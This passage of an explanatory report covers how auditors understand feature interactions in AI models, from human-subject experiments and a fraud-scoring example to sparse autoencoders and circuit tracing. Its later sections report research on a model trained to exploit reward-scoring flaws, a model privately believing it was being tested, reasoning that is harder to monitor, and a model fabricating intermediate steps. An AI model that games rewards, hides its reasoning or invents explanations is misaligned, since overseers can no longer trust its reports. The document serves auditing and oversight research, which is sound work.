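These percentages don't carry over to an additive summary of a model whose features interact, because Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting by the same amount in every trial, whereas an additive summary's large errors may all fall on one rare combination of features. Its average correctness can then be very high despite those errors.

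### Predicting the model and missing its mistake

People who can predict a model can still be no better at catching its errors, and in one large set of experiments the people who predicted best did worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, participants saw a linear model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. They all saw the same apartments, and almost always the same predictions.

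People who saw the two-feature model and its weights predicted its output best. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

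The model was flawed because it was linear and had no interaction terms. A third bathroom is worth less in a one-bedroom apartment than in a four-bedroom one, and the model had no term for this. A bank's auditor could face the same problem with a purely additive fraud model whose weights are all visible and sensible but which lacks a combination of features it needs.

In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the harm returned but essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the odd apartment. They also suggest that people in the first two experiments stuck too close to the model's price because they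 had just written down a good guess of it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the fourth experiment didn't ask for that guess. Either way, a bank could have auditors write down the score they think a payment deserves before they see the model's, and use software to flag rare combinations.

The participants were members of the public, but professionals also miss faults shown on the screen. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore an income model with one of two popular tools. One showed the curves of an additive model, and the other showed Shapley values for boosted trees. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which put a spike at 38 in the model's predictions.

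Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd about age. Across all four planted faults, the group raised a suspicion in 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion as a suspicion. Yet the data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

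Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners and gave about half of them explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but it didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use or whether they mentioned any suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model on the ready side of the scale. A bank that asks its auditors only whether they are satisfied may therefore approve a model whose explanation is wrong.

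### What the experiments leave out

Few of these experiments tell us directly about interactions.

| Experiment | Did the model contain interactions? | Did their order vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | No | No |
| Hase and Bansal | Probably (neural networks), but nobody measured them | No |
| Dinu and colleagues | Not in ridge or lasso; possibly in the model that SHAP explained | No |
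| Kaur and colleagues | Not in the additive model; probably in the boosted trees | No |
| Baer and colleagues | No, one stretch of the curve decided the class | No |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Probably (neural networks) | Only indirectly, through the depth of a decision tree |

The last study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), comes closest. It asked 340 people to predict the outputs of one of two neural networks, which classified wines and mushrooms from six features. Participants saw the weights of an additive model, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. The trees were two or three levels deep, so a path could combine at most two or three features. Depth made no significant difference to accuracy. This is weak evidence that interaction order doesn't matter, because a deeper tree need not contain a higher-order interaction (even an additive model can need a deeper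 tree). The researchers had also excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension check.

In these results, the better display depended on the model. When people could see the explanation, they correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 79% of the time with trees and 66% with weights. For wine, people who had to answer from memory did better with weights, at 72% against 64% with trees. The mushroom data were more nonlinear than the wine data, which may explain the difference, but the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

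Participants also had to flip the network's decision by changing one feature, and they found this harder than predicting. Some repeated a change that had worked on an earlier case. This is a reasonable shortcut in an additive model, where the same change always moves the score in the same direction. But an auditor who used it on the payment model would learn from ordinary transfers that switching to a known payee lowers the score, then make the same switch on a large transfer and raise the score by 30.

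In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan tested explanations with people, including ones with pairs of features. However, participants saw the explanation of the same case they had to predict, so they may have read off part of the answer. The paper assumes that models with interactions beyond pairs are no longer interpretable, which such a test could check. Even pairs can be hard for some people to read. In *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly read a heat map of two features, whereas Hegselmann's doctors read pairs about as well as single features.

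Psychologists have varied the order of interactions, in Halford's graphs and in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's classification task, but without an AI model or an explanation of one. A direct experiment could easily be built from two versions of the fraud model. The first would score 40 when exactly one of "new payee" and "large transfer" is present, and ignore the device. The second would score 40 when an odd number of all three features is present. Both would otherwise score 10, and both have an interaction share of 100% when every combination is equally common, but the interaction involves two features in the first version and three in the second. Shepard's participants found the equivalent of the second version much harder to learn from examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether a good display removes this difference.

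### Choosing cases that test the interaction

If the bank tests its auditors on 100 random payments, with each of the two features present in 5% of payments, the chance that the test contains even one large transfer to a new payee (1 payment in 400) is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ = 22%

In the other 78% of such tests, an auditor who knows only the additive summary gets every hold-or-release decision right. The bank would need about 1,200 random payments for a 95% chance of including at least one critical case, and about 8,000 to expect 20, so it should select critical cases deliberately.

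To find critical cases in a real model, the bank can compare the model with its best additive summary and pick combinations where the two differ by enough to change a decision. The pair checks described earlier will supply many of these. The bank could make half of the test critical cases and half ordinary ones, and report the results separately. If the model has many features, the bank should vary the features outside the tested combination from question to question, so that auditors can't succeed by remembering a payment they have already seen.

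The test also needs decoys, which are combinations that look like exceptions but aren't. In the three-feature payment model, a large transfer to a new payee scores 10 from a familiar device and 70 from a new one. An auditor who has learned only that "both together score 10" will predict 10 in both cases and be wrong by 60 points for the new device.

Counterfactual questions work best in pairs that make the same change to two different payments. The auditor might predict how the model's output changes when a new payee replaces a known one, first for an ordinary transfer and then for a large one, both from a familiar device. The correct answers are +30 and −30. Subtracting the auditor's first answer from the second gives the interaction the auditor believes in, which can be compared directly with the model's −60. An auditor who assumes that the features' effects simply add will give the same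 answer twice, so the difference will be zero.

The bank can then assign auditors at random to four groups. All of them see the same past payments and scores, and they differ in what else they get:

1. nothing;
2. the additive summary;
3. the additive summary and the list of exceptions, or whatever display the bank plans to use;
4. the additive summary and a placebo list, which names combinations that don't interact.

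Auditors can also be compared with a computer that applies the additive summary perfectly. If they don't outscore it on the critical cases, they haven't shown any knowledge of the interactions, even if they do well on the other cases.

To test whether auditors catch errors, the bank can give them several versions of the model, some with a fault in one combination and some without. In one version, the score for a large transfer to a new payee might be far too low. Another might lack an interaction that past outcomes clearly support, as the apartment model did. The auditors approve or reject each version and say which combination is wrong. The bank should also count how often they reject versions without a fault, since an auditor could reject all the faulty versions simply by rejecting every version.

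### Scoring the answers with the lens model equation

Accuracy on critical cases is the simplest score, but the lens model equation can show why an auditor did well or badly. The AI's output takes the place of the environment, and the auditor's predictions are the judgments. This is an application of the equation, not a published protocol:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

As before, *r* is the overall correlation, and Rₑ and Rₛ measure how well additive formulas fit the model and the auditor, respectively. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between their residuals. If all the features are on/off, the feature list is complete, and the model always gives the same payment the same score, a positive C indicates that the auditor tracked at least some of the interactions.

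Suppose the test uses all eight combinations of the three-feature payment model equally often. The best additive summary explains 43% of the variance, so Rₑ is 0.65. Five hypothetical auditors would score as follows.

| What the auditor does | r | G | Rₛ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all eight scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Knows them, but adds random error as variable as the scores | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
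| Applies the best additive summary | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Starts at 10, adds 30 each for payee and size, ignores the device | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.00 | – |
| Thinks payee and size together always score 10 | 0.38 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |

(C has no value for the perfectly additive auditors, because their formulas leave nothing out. A real person who thought additively would make some random errors and have a C near zero.)

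Judged by *r* alone, the careless expert is barely better than someone applying the additive summary. C distinguishes the two and suggests how each could improve. The expert needs to be more careful, and the other auditor needs to learn the exceptions. The auditor in the last row has the lowest *r* but knows something about the interaction that the two additive auditors don't. This auditor's C is positive, but it still misses the decoy by 60 points, so a positive C isn't enough to show that an auditor is adequate.

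C is also noisy. If an auditor's answers are independent, a C below about 0.32 could easily be due to chance with 40 answers, as could a C below about 0.20 with 100.

The bank's usual payments are a different mix from those in the test, so these correlations describe only the test. To estimate how often an auditor will be right in practice, the bank should weight the result for each combination by how often it occurs among its usual payments.

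### How a passed test can still mislead

- The test covers only the interactions that someone has already found. An auditor can score 100% and know nothing about a combination that the pair checks missed.
- A perfect score on a short test proves little. An auditor who gets 20 critical cases out of 20 could still have an error rate of up to about 14% on such cases (the 95% limit). Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row.
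- Correlation ignores constant errors. An auditor who predicts every score 30 points too high has an *r* of 1 and would expect the bank to hold every payment. The bank should also report the average error in points.
- The auditor may depend on the display. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' mushroom task, people who used trees fell from 79% to 64% when they had to work from memory.
- Test conditions can be kinder than the job. If half of the questions involve exceptions, auditors will look for them, and may stop looking when exceptions turn up once in 400 payments. A warning about unusual combinations has the same effect unless the bank's everyday software gives it too.
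- Retraining can change the interactions while leaving the model's overall accuracy the same, so a result for last year's version may not apply to this year's.
- An auditor who predicts the model perfectly may still approve a bad rule, such as the asthma pattern.

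## Auditing a language model through its internal features

The bank's fraud model works from a short list of features that somebody wrote down, but a language model has no such list. It takes words as input and computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, to produce its answer. People can't understand these numbers by reading them, so auditors need a way to find features in them before testing how the features combine.

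### Turning activity into named features

A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one of those lists. Suppose that a model's activity at one layer, while it processes one word, is a list *h* of 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder converts *h* into a much longer list *z*, perhaps 30,000 entries and nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds *h* from the few that are not:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

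Each feature *i* has a direction *dᵢ*, a fixed list of 4,000 numbers, and *zᵢ* measures how strongly the feature is active. The constant *b* is the same for every word. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* accurately and for using few features at a time.

Nobody chooses these features in advance, so developers have to work out what each one means. Because there can be millions, they usually have another language model do this. That model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a short description of the feature, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

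Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a feature's name is based only on when the feature is active, not on how it affects the output. Researchers test that effect separately by *steering*, or turning a feature up or down and watching how the answer changes. In one Anthropic demonstration, turning a "transit infrastructure" feature up to five times its maximum made the model advise walking across the bridge to a nearby shop, when it had originally advised just walking. Ronge et al. repeated this kind of work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart. An auditor should treat a feature's name as a guess that still needs testing.

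### Why the effects need not add up

Features can interact in their effects on the answer even though the formula for *h* is a sum. The sum only reconstructs the activity at one layer. The rest of the model then processes that activity, and a single unit with a threshold is enough to make two features interact.

Suppose each of two features adds 1 to some quantity *s* in the activity. A later unit stays at zero until *s* exceeds 1, and the model's output is

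10 + 30s − 60 × max(0, s − 1)

The output is 10 with neither feature, 40 with either one and 10 with both. This is the same pattern as in the payment model, even though the two features' contributions to the activity add exactly. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects on the output would also add if the later layers only scaled and added. But real language models have nonlinear units in every layer, and their *attention* mechanism, which moves information from one word to another, multiplies parts of the activity together.

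### Sixteen features at a time

How far the effects depart from adding up therefore has to be measured. Ma and colleagues use the 384 random combinations per prompt described earlier, keeping each of the 16 most active features with a probability of one half. They subtract the contributions *zᵢdᵢ* of the removed features at one layer and one word, and leave the rest of the activity unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They then let the model finish and record one number about the answer, such as how much higher the model scores the correct form of a verb than the wrong one. The share of variation in this number that an additive summary fails to predict on new combinations estimates the interaction share for that prompt.

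The main experiments covered six tasks on three open models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), for 18 settings in total. The tasks were simple, such as copying a name, recalling a fact or working out who received something. With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median interaction share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%.

| Average over the 18 settings | Additive fit | With pairs added |
|---|---|---|
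| Rank correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Loss from choosing the combination that the fit ranks first, as a share of the range | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Combinations for which the fit gets the direction of the change wrong | 9.0% | 5.1% |

The bottom row, which averages the figures for the separate settings, shows how often the additive fit was wrong about whether removing a combination of features raised or lowered the score relative to the untouched model. The fit was wrong about 1 time in 11. This matters because auditors usually report the direction of an effect ("this feature pushed the model toward that answer"), and an auditor who looked only at the top row might ignore interactions.

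Most of these mistakes probably involve small changes. Ma and colleagues also calculate how much of the total squared difference between combinations comes from pairs that the fit puts in the wrong order, which averaged about 0.1%. They prove that for the best additive fit, this figure can never exceed the interaction share. If a fit reverses two combinations, its error on the difference between them must be at least as large as the difference itself, so large reversals need large errors. But the guarantee covers only the total, so a fit can satisfy it and still completely reverse a rare combination, as with the payment model.

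Pairs usually accounted for between 60% and 90% of what the additive fit missed, although for Gemma's number comparisons they accounted for only 28%. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse predictions in all 18 settings, so pairs did not help merely by adding parameters. This is encouraging for describing the interactions briefly, but the percentages are for all 120 pairs together, and an auditor would want to know whether three of them matter or a hundred.

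To test whether any 16 directions would have done as well, the researchers mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and add up to the same total, then reran the test. The learned features interacted less than the mixtures in every setting. For verb agreement in Mistral, the share due to interactions was 2.2% for the learned features and 12.0% for the mixtures, while for Mistral's number comparisons the two were nearly tied (6.5% and 6.6%). Mixing leaves the average squared size of the disturbance unchanged, so a larger disturbance does not explain why the mixtures did worse. The result is encouraging because an autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activity with few features, yet the features it learns also suit the computation that follows.

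The shares are low partly because the main results come from fairly late layers, after which the model has less computation left in which features can interact.

| | Earlier layer | Layer in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparing numbers | 32% (layer 8) | 6% (layer 21) |
| Mistral, recalling facts | 27% (layer 8) | 6% (layer 24) |
| Mistral, copying names | 18% (layer 8) | 2% (layer 24) |

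Using a late layer doesn't always keep the share low. When Llama copied names, the share was 4.5% at layer 21 but 26% at layer 27. The share also tends to grow with the number of features. In a smaller Gemma model, it rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20 for number comparisons.

### When the features steer the model

Additive fits did far worse in a test closer to how people use features in practice. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama, each for a different layer, and added them in 1,024 combinations while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects.

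| Effect on the share of correct answers | Additive fit | With pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Variation left unexplained | 64% | 39% |
| Rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |

Including feature pairs did not help in every subject. It raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, and the ranking also got slightly worse in three other subjects. A fit with 137 numbers can do worse on new combinations than one with 17 if the additional numbers mostly capture chance patterns in the sample.

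The two experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference caused the drop. The steering test added directions at 16 layers instead of removing existing contributions at one. It also counted correct answers, which depend on a threshold, while the 18 settings mostly scored the model's preference between two words on a log-odds scale. The earlier fraud model was perfectly additive in log-odds, but its interaction share was 33% once the bank turned its output into "hold" or "release". Some of the 64% could also come from thresholding. An auditor who cares about decisions still has to deal with those interactions.

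The good results in the 18 settings also don't show that an additive summary would be adequate for an audit. Each setting covers only one layer, so an interaction between a feature in layer 8 and another in layer 20 can't appear. Everything outside the 16 features is held fixed, which hides any interaction between those features and the rest of the model. A typical sampled combination lacks about eight of the model's 16 strongest features, so, like the impossible customers, it may never occur when the model runs normally.

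No person took part in any of this, either. A computer achieved the correlation of 0.996 using 137 numbers fitted to one prompt, and it fits another 137 for each new prompt.

### Putting combinations into the dictionary

PolySAE, the tool by Koromilas and colleagues that can tell "Starbucks" from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee, changes the way the autoencoder rebuilds the activity:

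h ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

When the features "star" and "coffee" are both active, PolySAE can add a direction that neither feature adds alone. With 30,000 features there are about 450 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared patterns, and 64 patterns are enough in practice. For GPT-2 Small, the pair and triple terms add only about 3% to the autoencoder's size.

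Across four language models, simple classifiers that read concepts off the features scored about 8% higher on F1, a standard accuracy score, and the tool rebuilt the activity about as well as before. The weights on pairs barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features occur together, which suggests that the tool learned more than which words tend to appear together.

However, an auditor of the answer needs to know how later layers combine the features' effects, and the pair terms describe only how features combine to make up the activity at one layer. The pair terms also make a feature's contribution to that activity depend on which other features are active, so a reader cannot look it up once and reuse it everywhere.

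### Tracing one answer

A different approach is to follow a single answer through all the layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. They build it in steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculation a layer performs. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
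2. Run the prompt, and at each point add whatever correction makes the imitation match the real model exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as errors that nobody can interpret.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, meaning which earlier words the model draws on at each word. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity times a constant, and the input to each feature is the sum of the arrows pointing at it.
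4. Delete the features and arrows that matter least. This typically removes nine features in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.
5. Have a person group the remaining features by meaning and label the groups.
6. Check the result on the original model by suppressing or swapping groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the paper's graph of feature interactions, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features then combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

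The researchers then tested this on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing because the graph implied a specific new answer and the model gave it.

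### What the arrows leave out

Freezing makes the arrows easy to read, but it also makes every graph additive near the prompt it describes. In the threshold version of the payment model, a large transfer to a new payee has both features, so the later unit is on. Each feature raises the score by 30 directly and lowers it by 60 through that unit, for a net effect of −30. The constant part is 70, so the total is 70 − 30 − 30 = 10, which is the correct score.

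| Change to the payment | Score predicted from the arrows | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Remove one feature | 40 | 40 |
| Remove both features | 70 | 10 |

The last prediction fails because the unit switches off, and the arrows for this payment can't show that. So an auditor who wants to know how features interact needs graphs for several related prompts, or experiments like the swap from Texas to California.

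The graphs are also hard to read. Even after pruning, a single graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in an hour or two. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that an audit with these tools would have a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety, so a graph that shows no problem is weak evidence that a model is safe.

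In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a small 18-layer model, the best transcoder without corrections chose the same next word as the original model about half the time, on prompts selected to leave out the easy cases. A transcoder may also get the right answer through a different calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model, whose workings are known, in which the transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. The usual training reward for using few features can encourage this. An auditor could then see a simple sum where the model actually combines intermediate results. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

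Other tools also save computation at a similar risk. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use linear regression over many prompts to look for connections between features. On a benchmark, their method found connections as accurately as established methods did, with a fraction of the computation. They say that the linear form approximates a nonlinear computation, and a nonlinear version of the method produced similar maps. But if the payment model's two features are each present half the time, linear regression gives each a weight of zero, so the map would show no arrow from either feature to the score they jointly determine.

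### Why the model looked at that word

The largest gap in the original graphs was attention. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but an auditor learns almost nothing from it. Step 3 froze the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another.

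Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. An attention head, one of the many small components that move information between words, gives each earlier word a score. Apart from some constant and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at the current word and one at the earlier word:

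score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here *zᵢ* and *z′ⱼ* are the activities of the two features, and *wᵢⱼ* is a fixed number for that head. If either feature is absent, the term is zero, so each term is strictly an interaction. With 100 active features at each word, one score has 10,000 terms, and researchers read the largest.

For Aunt Sally, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads only, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop responding. When the researchers froze the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. This kind of backup is also an interaction, and it misleads auditors who remove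 one part at a time, because removing either of two parts that back each other up changes little and so both look unimportant.

The scores still don't fully explain which words the model attends to. Earlier words compete for attention, so the model may attend to one word because another scored low, and people have to search for such cases by hand. An auditor learns more about attention, but the method gives up the simple multiplication in step 3 for the model's other layers, so the auditor has to trust the remaining arrows a little less.

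### Searching for a planted objective

Some researchers have tested the whole auditing process by hiding a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three teams found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke odd behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

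Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and each successful team had several of them. Access to training data may have mattered as much as access to the model's internals, and outside auditors often have neither.

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for a model with the same kind of objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in scoring systems, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The researchers found features that represent such flaws and were surprised to see them active in every conversation with a user, whether or not the topic was relevant.

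For the soup question, though, those features had only a small role in the graph. Most of the influence toward "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which training had apparently linked directly to the word. Yet when the researchers suppressed the scoring-flaw features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A reader who checked only the largest arrows would have missed the features that revealed the objective. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, so the example shows that a graph can explain a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

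In a more recent exercise, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave AI agents a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the training data. This removes one of the doubts about the earlier exercise, although the new one did not test human auditors.

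### Clearer neurons and activity turned into text

Some of the problems with graphs arise because the second network never matches the model exactly. Cammarata argues that researchers may not need this second network. They adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the classic example, a neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this mixing on that model's design and on weak tools. People could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but they could make sense of 99% to 100% of them after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

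If the same holds for language models, an auditor could study the model itself, without an imitation of it or error terms. Anthropic's November 2026 finding that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts supports part of this. But a single fact usually involves many neurons, so even if each neuron is clear, the auditor still has to work out how they combine. Ma and colleagues' test would work on neurons as well as on features, and would show whether neurons interact more or less than the features an autoencoder finds.

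Anthropic's interpretability team announced a turn toward nearer-term safety work in December 2026. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. One reason for the near-term focus is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

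Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool for such translation. One language model turns a list of activations into a description, and another turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the two together for how closely the result matches the original, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

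Text descriptions appeal to an auditor because they can express how features interact, as in "the transfer looks safe because the bank telephones customers about new payees", which a list of separate features cannot do. But the training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true or readable, only for helping the second model rebuild the activity. A description that helps rebuild the activity at one layer also doesn't necessarily show what later layers do with it. It could name both features correctly and still be wrong about what they do together.

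Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### What is left for a person to check

When one model describes another's internals in prose, the human auditor reads the description instead of following the interactions among features. The limit of three or four interacting features doesn't affect the auditor's ability to read the description, but it still applies when they check whether the description is correct.

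Better presentation can help with part of this. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 students check written solutions to school math problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, and nine of the ten contained an error. For each solution, the student had to say whether it was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

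| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps, with colored values | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Steps as lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The middle column, which measures how well students found the faulty steps, is more reliable than the first, where someone who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Students did better on both measures with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences among the three were not significant for overall accuracy, and neither were the differences in time between formats. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake,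 but it reports separate comparisons between the formats.) Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a clearer display leads people to reject sound reasoning.

The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and let students move through the steps at their own pace, so the benefit may not come from the graph alone. More importantly, the students could check each step using only what was on the page. A summary of a model's internals can be coherent and still describe a computation that never happened, and no layout will reveal that. Written reasoning has the same weakness. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku worked backward from the answer it was supposed to reach and invented an intermediate result that would lead there, which checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

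The auditor can instead test the summary. If the summary attributes the model's approval of a payment to two features together, the auditor can run the model four times: unchanged, without the first feature, without the second, and with neither. Subtraction then gives the interaction, as with the four scores in the payment table. The auditor doesn't have to understand the layers in between or trust the model that wrote the summary. It is best to write down the expected results before running the model, as with the stockbroker's graphs.

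It also helps to know how often a summarizing model is right. An auditor can test it on models with deliberately planted interactions and on similar models without them, then count how many planted interactions it reports and how many it invents. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' benchmark, agents examined only the first kind of model.

The four runs check only the pair mentioned in the summary. The 137-run check of all pairs among 16 features also works here if the auditor starts from the untouched model and removes features instead of adding them. Ma and colleagues needed 384 runs per prompt, so 137 is practical. Removing features also keeps the model closer to its actual state when it answers, and it exposes features that back each other up, as long as there are only two of them. A computer can do the runs and subtractions, and the auditor can start with the pairs that changed the answer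 but are missing from the summary.
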